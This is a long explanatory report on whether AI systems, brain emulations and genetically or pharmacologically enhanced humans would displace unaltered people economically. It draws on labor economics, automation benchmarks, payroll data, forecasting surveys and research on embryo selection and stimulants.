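# Whether AI and Altered Human Minds Would Displace Unaltered Humans in Future Economies

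## What the claim says and which kinds of worker it compares

Since the late 1980s, a small group of roboticists, economists and philosophers, recently joined by a larger group, has debated what would happen to ordinary people in an economy that also contained AI and altered human minds. One answer is that AI systems and altered minds, including human minds copied into computers, would do most of the work, and people with unaltered brains could not compete with them. This work is mainly cognitive, such as reasoning, designing, writing and managing, though several writers who hold this view expect robots to take over physical work too.

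The claim combines predictions about what engineers can build, what it would cost, who would own it and what the law would allow. Someone can accept one of these and reject another, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Three kinds of worker

An unaltered human is a person whose brain has not been engineered, fitted with an implant or copied. Using a computer or an AI assistant does not make a person altered.

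Altered human minds come in two forms. One is a living brain improved through genetic selection or editing, drugs or implants. The other is an emulation, software that reproduces the internal workings of one particular brain. The economist Robin Hanson called such software an "upload" in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and later shortened "emulation" to "em". A person with an improved brain still takes about two decades to grow up. An emulation of a trained adult could start work as soon as someone copied it, so as a worker it resembles AI more than it resembles a person with an implant. In an interview with Paula Klein, *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson counted emulations as one route to human-level AI. This report groups minds by their origin, so it counts emulations as altered human minds.

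AI here means thinking done by systems that were not copied from a human brain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all economically valuable work, a definition the economist Pascual Restrepo also uses in *We Won't be Missed* (2025).

Some cases are hard to classify. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: AI, large computer networks together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biology. He thought that a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. That PhD is unaltered by the definition above. The economic question is how much less the PhD and workstation would achieve together if the PhD left. Hanson applied much the same test to "cyborg" workers, who are equipped with computer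 aids. He argued that as long as human-level AI does not exist, the aids could do far less without a human brain. If removing the person ever made no difference, the machine would be doing the work, even if the person still held the job.

Edited emulations are harder to classify as either AI or altered human minds. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) imagined uploads that outsource arithmetic, then language, then running their own lives to outside modules. A faithful copy of someone's brain belongs with the altered human minds, but software assembled from parts of many brains no longer reproduces any one person, and "AI" describes it about as well. There is no sharp line between the two categories, and the distinction hardly matters to an unaltered person competing with either for work.

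Improved living brains may turn out to matter little. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) dismissed the genetically engineered superhuman as "just a second-rate kind of robot", because its designers would have to build it from protein, with neurons that switch less than a thousand times a second.

### Four meanings of "dominate"

The claim that new kinds of mind would dominate an economy could mean that they would do most of the cognitive work, receive most of the income, outnumber people, or hold power over laws and armed force. People often confuse these meanings.

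A hypothetical island has 1,000 people and 19,000 machine workers. Each machine does as much work as one islander, so the machines do 95% of the work. After paying for power and repairs, the island has $100 million a year to share out, of which $5 million goes to wages and $95 million to the machines' owners. If every islander owns an equal stake in the machines, each receives $100,000, including only $5,000 in wages. The machines outnumber the people and do most of the work, but people receive all the income and, since only they vote, also hold the power.

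Suppose instead that ten of the islanders own every share. Everyone keeps the same job, but the other 990 people live on $5,000 a year. Or suppose that the 19,000 workers are emulations with a legal right to keep what they earn. The $95 million then goes to them instead of to humans, and the vote might go to them too. The labor share, the fraction of total income paid as wages, is 5% in the first two versions but 100% in the emulation version, because an emulation's earnings are also wages. A high labor share is therefore reassuring for unaltered people only if they do the labor.

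Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, described a future close to the first version of the island. In it, efficient machines replace workers, but owners stay owners until they sell, and voters could tax robot industries and lower the retirement age "towards birth". Hanson also separated work from wealth. He advised people who did not want to become heavily copied uploads to expect a "rich but marginalized lineage", with a declining fraction of the world's wealth and population. Bostrom likewise distinguished two ways a group can be outcompeted. It can lose its resources and die out, or it can survive without shrinking while its share of population and wealth keeps falling. Economists now treat the questions separately too. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists income distribution and decision-making power as two of its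 nine "Grand Challenges".

### How a wage is set, and why the better worker does not always get the job

Employers will hire another worker as long as that worker adds more to revenue than their wage. Economists call this added revenue the worker's marginal product. Suppose a bakery hires a fourth baker and sells 40 more loaves a day, keeping $3 from each after paying for flour. The fourth baker adds $120 a day, and competition between bakeries for staff pushes pay toward that amount.

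A new machine can raise or lower the figure. A bigger oven lets each baker make more bread, so it is a complement to the baker and tends to raise the wage. A robot that kneads and shapes the dough is a substitute, and no bakery will pay a baker more than the robot would cost for the same bread. Some systems are both. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of image-reading software, which substitutes for a radiologist in reading scans but serves as a tool in the wider job of talking to patients and deciding what to do.

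How similar two workers are therefore matters a good deal. Hanson told Klein that ordinary machines differ so much from people that each can be better than the other at many jobs. But emulations are so similar to people that if they were much better at some jobs, they would probably be better at nearly all.

Even then people might keep working because of opportunity cost, which is the value of the best thing a worker or machine could have done instead. The standard example is an investor who types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay that the blog Noahpinion reposted in 2026, applies this to AI. Suppose a gigaflop of compute (computing capacity) produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces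 $200. The AI is five times as productive as the human doctor, but if only one gigaflop is available, assigning the AI to engineering and the human to medicine yields $2,200. Moving the AI to medicine would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medical work. The human has what economists call a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning a lower opportunity cost there.

The example depends on compute being scarce. Since the AI does five times as much doctoring per hour, replacing the human takes a fifth of a gigaflop. At $2,000 per gigaflop that costs $400, so the human is cheaper at $200. If compute becomes so plentiful that a gigaflop rents for $100, the replacement costs $20, and no clinic will pay the human more than that. The doctor still has a comparative advantage in something but can no longer earn a living from it. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the forum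 LessWrong, uses horses to make the same point, that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

Smith accepts part of this. He claims only that well-paid human work is possible, and says it depends on some limit on AI that does not also limit people, such as a shortage of chips. Horses lost out because they competed with other uses for city land and human care, and people could lose out to data centers in the same way if both needed the same energy. But Smith does not accept the argument about cheap compute. He argues that a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI, so AI's opportunity cost would keep rising. In Restrepo's model, once computers can do all essential work, each extra unit of compute adds a constant amount to output, and the price of compute settles at that amount. Much of the disagreement about future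 wages is over whether that price would level off or keep rising.

### The argument as four premises

Put in order, the case for displacement runs like this:

1. Engineers can make AI, emulations or improved brains that are able to do what unaltered people do.
2. These minds do the work at a lower cost than unaltered people.
3. Governments and customs let them compete.
4. No large class of work needs an unaltered human.

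Together these support the claim about work. The claims about income, numbers or power also depend on who owns the machines, how fast they multiply, or who can vote.

The premise that such minds are possible holds if any one route succeeds, so a permanent failure of brain emulation would not refute it if AI succeeded. It would be false if every route stalled, a possibility Vinge took seriously. A minority at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of the day could have been as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Vinge wrote that hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". Displacement does not depend on machines waking up, though, because a machine that does an accountant's work displaces the accountant whether or not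 it is conscious.

A machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person. Restrepo allows that AGI could make it feasible to automate all work without making all of it worth automating. If a task takes $100 of compute (50 units at $2 each), a person who will do it for $80 keeps the job. People can also respond to competition by accepting lower pay, down to a subsistence wage, the lowest income that keeps a worker going. "Could not compete" can therefore mean that people work for less than they used to or, more severely, that the machine costs less than a person's food and shelter. The cost premise fails outright if machines stay more expensive than people for most work, and it may fail for some jobs long after it holds for others. Hanson expected janitors to be safe for longer than programmers, because early uploads would lack good bodies.

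Several of these writers doubted that politics could block the competition for long. Vinge argued that advances in automation give such an advantage that a country which bans them only ensures "that someone else will get them first". Hanson thought that without a world government or strong international agreements a ban would only delay uploads, and he preferred taxing them and compensating the losers. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-making power, could control such competition over the long run. These are arguments from incentives, and a restriction that major powers enforced for decades would be strong evidence against them. Partial restrictions can matter too. Moravec proposed letting people convert themselves into robots only if they gave up their legal standing as humans and left Earth, and Smith would limit the energy and land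 that data centers can take.

The remaining premise is that very little work needs an unaltered human. It would be false if customers insisted on people, if the law reserved important work for them, or if some tasks resisted automation. Even a small set of such tasks could matter a great deal. Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a chain held back by its weakest links. If machines eventually do every task, labor's share of income goes to zero. If people permanently keep some set of tasks, capital's share goes to zero instead, because human work becomes scarce while everything around it gets cheap. Restrepo doubts that any such set exists among essential tasks. In response to the argument that medicine needs a "human touch", he says few parents would deny a sick child a far better AI diagnosis to preserve it. That is persuasive for diagnosis, but less so for the work of a priest or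 a judge, which people may value partly because a person does it.

### From robot successors to models of AGI

Speculation about engineered people and ultraintelligent machines is older than the economic argument, and at first it did not concern wages. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traces the idea of engineered people through the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who predicted in 1923 that genetics would be used to make people healthier and smarter, and J. D. Bernal, who wrote about bionic implants in 1929. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself.

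Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) described an evolutionary succession in which machines learn to maintain and improve themselves and human DNA "will find itself out of a job". By 1993 he had predicted that robots would reach human competence between 2030 and 2040, and he was cheerful about the "long, comfortable retirement" to follow. Vinge, writing the same year, was gloomier and expected truly productive work to be done by a shrinking elite. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

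In 1994, Hanson applied labor economics to the question. He assumed that AI would prove hard to develop and that brain emulation would come first, then asked what would happen to pay when an employer could copy a trained worker. He concluded that wages would fall steeply while total wealth rose, and he expanded this scenario into the 2016 book *The Age of Em*. In a 2004 chapter, Bostrom focused on selection, asking which kinds of mind would be left after a long period of such competition.

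Academic economists began studying the subject in large numbers only in the 2020s, through work on AI. Restrepo names Anton Korinek and his collaborators among those already working on the transition to AGI. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research held a conference at Stanford, and its papers make up a volume that Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek introduce as a study of intelligence becoming "easily reproducible and abundant". Most models in this newer work have two inputs, people and compute. Hanson's uploads now get less attention, although a model in which compute replaces labor applies in much the same way whether or not the software began as someone's brain.

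Economists disagree mainly about how complete automation will be and how soon it will matter. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that large gains will come only after machines take over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that limit output. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, for example, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the forecast in its title on Jones's essay, even though Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

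## How much cognitive work AI does now, alone and with people

The premise that AI can do what unaltered people do can now be partly tested. Researchers give AI systems real jobs and count how many they finish, and economists look for the effects in payroll records. By the end of 2026, AI could complete about two-fifths of one broad set of freelance projects, but total employment showed little sign of an effect.

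### Paid projects without a human worker

The most direct test of whether AI can substitute for human workers is to take a job that someone paid a freelancer to do and give it to an AI agent, a model that works through many steps using software tools. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 such projects, including animation, product design, building plans and data analysis. Most came from professionals on Upwork, a freelance platform. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

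The agent receives the written brief and the input files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best of six agents passed 2.5% of the time. Evaluators judged 46% of the AI deliverables to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete. Some failures were crude, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that by November 2026 the model had the best rate, 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Roughly half of the gain since October 2025 therefore came with Fable 5.2.

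The 41.3% figure applies only to the kinds of projects in the index, not to all remote work. The index leaves out work that requires a team or conversation with the client, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Those exclusions probably raise AI's score. But Mazeika and colleagues also dropped most content writing because AI could already do much of it, and that lowers the score. The rate also measures the share of projects completed, not the share of pay. In 2025 the leading agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only 1.2% of the total pay ($1,720 of $143,991) because they paid less than average.

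*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a test that comes closer to an ongoing job. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade a colleague's. The models had to gather the context themselves. The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Work at that level can save a colleague time, but someone still has to find and fix what is wrong. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models, including the two newer ones in its title. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

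### Work inside an AI company

AI companies have handed more of their own work to AI than most employers have. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct Claude and review its code instead of writing line by line.

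Who decides what to do is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI performs. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, a figure also reported by Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share was under 1% in February. People supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so it is weak evidence for the exact share. The rise since February is more persuasive, because a constant bias in the ratings would have inflated both months' figures.

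METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, and it attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI. Most of AI's contribution came from helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

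### What payrolls show

HRD America reported in December that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000. Any large effect of AI on employment must therefore be limited to particular groups, most likely young people in office jobs.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP to track employment since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It ranks occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% by June 2026 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable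 gap.

The gap seems to have arisen because employers hired fewer young people, while the number they let go changed little. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it more to complement their own work, employment is flat or rising. Young workers also lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that depend on knowledge picked up through practice. Firms replacing junior analysts with software would produce this pattern, but so might several other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP sample does.

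Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in both the US and the UK. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. According to a November 2026 report by Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Canadian result suggests that AI may not explain the whole decline in other countries. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but it is still unclear by how much.

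### Why ability can run ahead of displacement

Part of the explanation is that a job consists of many tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, with gaps that are hard to predict. He adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. For example, an AI agent can draft an estate agent's listings, but the estate agent still has to show buyers around the house.

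Reliability matters too, because somebody has to check the work. Suppose a client can hire a freelancer for $200, or first try an AI that costs $30 and takes $20 of the client's time to check. If the AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, the client spends $50 and nearly always has to hire the freelancer as well, for an average total of $245. At a success rate of 21% the average is $208, still more than the freelancer alone. At 41.3% it falls to $167. In this example, trying the AI first saves money only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. AI's success rate could therefore rise almost tenfold from 2.5% without displacing any freelance work, and the next model could then displace a good deal of it at once.

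AI models are less reliable on longer tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do tasks that take a human expert "at least" 16 hours. METR's usual standard is a 50% success rate. For an 80% success rate, METR put the same model's limit at tasks that take an expert 3 hours and 6 minutes, and an employer who needs 99% would have to use it for even shorter tasks.

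Automating one step also moves the delay to the next. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it 45 times faster, the whole project is only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. The gap between the 45-fold figure for Anthropic's code output and METR's twofold estimate of overall progress follows this pattern, although the two have different baselines. The Decoder reported that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Jones makes the same weak-link argument about the whole economy.

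Finally, the statistics lag behind the technology. The ADP data end in June 2026, five months before the model that scored 41.3% came out. Employers also need time to reorganize, and they can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore good evidence about the effects of 2025's AI, but weaker evidence about what employers will do with current AI.

### When a person improves the result

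People often answer claims of displacement by arguing that a person working with AI beats AI alone, so people will keep a role in the economy. Chess is the usual example. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, two amateurs running three computers beat teams that included grandmasters with computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' better method of working with the machines.

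The human contribution shrank as the programs improved. Chess engines are now so much stronger than any person that a player who overrules one will usually choose a worse move. Chess therefore supports the reply while the machine still has weaknesses that a person can recognize, but is evidence against it as a permanent rule.

Research on other tasks shows a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them tended to help when people outperformed the AI and to lower the result when the AI outperformed people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In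 another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks, and fared significantly better on tasks that involved creating something.

The difficulty is knowing when to overrule the AI. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 cases right. A reviewer who corrects four of its ten errors but wrongly changes six of its correct answers brings the total down to 88. Even a competent professional can do harm this way, because correct answers are so much more common than errors. As the AI improves, errors become an even smaller share of the answers under review.

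More recent experiments in medicine support this. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to manage written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without, but no higher than GPT-4 alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios to assess. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them. Users often left out details that the model needed, or failed to act on its correct suggestions. Both experiments used models that are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, which would help people working with them, but they are also stronger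 alone, which leaves less for a person to add.

In forecasting, people and machines are close enough in accuracy that combining them might well help. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for skilled forecasters "plus AI", but the firm has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the Metaculus contest Wilson describes did not test the combination.

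People are most likely to add something when they know what the AI does not, such as what a client really wants, or when they choose the goal and let the AI carry it out. But AI is getting better at choosing, too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on picking the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

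Even where a person and an AI work best as a pair, the work may need far fewer people. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, as The Decoder describes it, people keep control of direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Every AI system in that company would have a human partner, but unless demand for the company's products grew about a hundredfold, most of the workers it replaced would have to find something else to do.

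### Physical work

Evidence on robots is thinner and less impressive. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The gain is large, but Anthropic ran the test itself, in simulation, where robots don't wear out or injure anyone. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant over 11 months. That was paid industrial work, but it was one repetitive job in a place arranged to suit it. Manufacturers must also build each robot, whereas a company can start another copy of a program almost at once. Hanson expected janitors to be safe for longer than programmers, which seems right so far, though he was writing about emulations.

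### Forecasts and their record

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey on when AI will overtake professionals at non-physical work. The institute polled AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in prediction contests, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI more narrowly than Restrepo does, as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much as human labor, so it could meet the definition and still be too expensive to displace anyone.

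The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier. Without that assumption, the typical expert's answers imply a roughly 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (half of 80%). Agreement could also come years after the ability itself.

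Recent forecasts of this kind have mostly underestimated progress. While that survey was still open, an AI model passed the three-hour mark on METR's 80% measure, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected for the end of the year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved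 one of those problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Errors this large and consistent suggest that 2050 is too late an estimate for the ability itself, although 18 months of fast progress on mathematics and software is too little evidence to show by how much. Forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared.

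## Raising the abilities of living human brains

If AI keeps improving at its current pace, people might try to keep up by improving themselves. Parents can already choose embryos with favorable genes, and some researchers hope to edit genes for intelligence. Adults can take stimulants, and a few patients have electrodes in their brains. Genetic methods may bring larger gains, but only for children who will not start work for about two decades. Stimulants act within hours but do little for healthy adults.

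### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize several eggs in a laboratory and usually transfer one embryo at a time to the womb. Before the transfer, a clinic can take a few cells from each embryo and read the DNA. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, and a polygenic score adds up these effects to predict it. The parents pick the embryo with the best score, and doctors transfer it without changing its DNA.

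The average benefit depends on three quantities:

expected gain = (expected maximum of n draws, in standard deviations) × (within-family correlation of the score with the trait) × (spread among siblings)

Choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score out of ten would raise IQ by about 4.9 points on average, assuming an illustrative correlation of 0.3 between the score and IQ (0 is a useless score and 1 a perfect one). The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points in the population but about 10.6 among siblings, so the expected gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6.

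The correlation has to come from comparing siblings, because among strangers a score can look accurate by picking up family wealth or ethnic background, which all of a couple's embryos share. The best current estimate comes from Nucleus Genomics, an American startup that sells the test. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, Nucleus tested its latest model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, and the model explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability within families. That is a correlation of about 0.44 (the square root of 0.19), which raises the gain from ten embryos to 7.2 points, the same as the company's own figure. With five embryos, the gain is 5.4 points. Nucleus also reports a gap of 14.3 points between the best and worst of ten embryos, but parents who would otherwise have taken an average embryo gain half of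 that.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated the gains from using a much more accurate score to select embryos. They assumed that common genetic variants account for half of the variation in adult intelligence and that the score captures all of that half. The score would then have a correlation of 0.71 with IQ, and the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The middle column below shows the gains from their simulation of 10 million couples. The right-hand column applies the formula with today's correlation of 0.44.

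| Embryos to choose from | Average gain, Shulman and Bostrom | Average gain at a correlation of 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.1 |

Each tenfold increase in embryos adds less than the one before. Shulman and Bostrom thought ten embryos might be the practical limit, because more would take several rounds of IVF.

Most patients do worse than the table suggests. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous researcher Gwern puts the median at about five embryos and notes that the best one may die in storage or fail to implant. With the best score available in 2016, choosing among ten embryos gained about 3 points before losses. When Gwern modeled the losses in two real groups of patients, the gains fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points. If the same share were lost today, a gain of 7.2 points would shrink to between 1 and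 2.

American companies first sold this kind of selection to prevent disease. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that in 2021 Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected by polygenic score, and in 2023 Orchid entered the market. Both refused to predict traits such as IQ. Nucleus began doing so in June 2025, and a month later its rival Herasight offered an IQ predictor, estimating a gain of six points for parents with five embryos. *How to Make Superbabies* puts the gain from Heliospect's earlier service at 3 to 7 points.

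In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said there was not enough evidence for polygenic screening to be offered as a clinical service. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a US self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its advertising. It found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

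The advertising ruling is compatible with a real average gain. At a correlation of 0.44, the higher-scoring of two embryos would have the higher IQ only about 65% of the time. That is a poor basis for promising parents their smartest child, but selecting the higher-scoring embryo still raises the average. Even the critical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses the same inputs as the formula above and concludes that the benefit for traits like IQ is "limited" rather than zero. A more serious gap in the evidence is that nobody has measured the adult intelligence of a selected child, because the oldest is about six.

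The limited use of IVF seems likely to be a bigger obstacle to embryo selection than a lack of demand. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of people in a recent study were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. But only 2–3% of American babies are born through IVF, which costs about $15,000 and requires weeks of hormones and minor surgery. If all of those babies gained 5.4 IQ points, the average for all newborns would rise by less than 0.2 points. By comparison, IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century without genetic selection.

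A gain of 7 IQ points would still help someone compete with other people. Shulman and Bostrom cite studies in which each point is associated with about 1% higher wages. But the gain wouldn't help someone compete with cheap software. In the earlier example of a clinic that could replace an hour of a doctor's work with $20 of compute, a doctor who did 7% more work per hour would be worth $21.40 an hour.

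### Repeated selection and gene editing

To get much larger gains, researchers would have to select many times before any child was born. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes Shulman and Bostrom's description of this procedure, called iterated embryo selection. Technicians would pick the best embryos, extract their stem cells, turn those cells into sperm and eggs within about six months, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Ten rounds might take five years instead of ten human generations, and in theory the gains could reach several standard deviations. The children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, and the laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

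Only some steps of iterated embryo selection work so far. Scientists have made germ cells, the precursors of sperm and eggs, from stem cells in mice, and *Recent advancements to increase success in assisted reproductive technologies in cattle* describes a proposal to use the method for breeding livestock. For humans, *Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived In Vitro Gametogenesis and Synthetic Embryos* still listed major biological obstacles in 2023. Laboratory-made eggs would be useful even without repeated rounds of selection, because a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos instead of five. Gwern thinks iterated selection is more than ten years away and that the first embryos could cost between $1 million and $100 million.

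Embryos can be edited as well as selected. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Nobody has shown that an edit can raise a healthy person's intelligence, and the likely gain is small. Gwern assumes about five safe edits per embryo, each worth 0.2 IQ points, which would add one point if we knew exactly which variants affect intelligence. But the variant that predicts intelligence is often only a neighbor of the one that affects it, and editing the neighbor does nothing. If the chance of having the right variant is as low as 10%, the expected gain is 5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or a tenth of a point.

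Selection avoids the problem because a variant near the causal one predicts just as well. Editing would become powerful only if technicians could safely make hundreds or thousands of different changes. A team made about 2,600 edits in a single cell in 2019, but Gwern doubts that this will soon extend to the separate, targeted changes that intelligence would require.

### Stimulants

Drugs can work without waiting for a new generation to grow up, and many office workers already use one, caffeine. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled experiments on three prescription stimulants. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved test performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, and by about 0.4 on recall and sustained attention. Modafinil improved it by 0.12, and amphetamine had no significant effect. Methylphenidate's overall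 gain would be about 3 points on the IQ scale, and it lasts only until the dose wears off.

Better attention does not always lead to better work. *Not so smart?* (Bowman et al., 2023) tested 40 healthy adults on each of these drugs and a placebo on different days. Participants had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a bag's weight limit. On the drugs they spent more time and made more moves, but they chose less well and were no more likely to find the best answer. The study was small and used only one kind of puzzle, though that puzzle resembles a manager's budgeting more closely than a recall test does. Stimulants may help a tired person get through a dull task, but these results give no reason to think they could offset the gains from even one new generation of AI models.

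### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons, and software translates it into words or movements. This greatly helps people who cannot speak. Willett and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS, a paralyzing disease, at 62 words per minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. Card and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, got 97.5% of words right with another ALS patient, who conversed at about 32 words per minute. People normally talk at about 160 words per minute, so a healthy person would communicate more slowly through either implant than by speaking.

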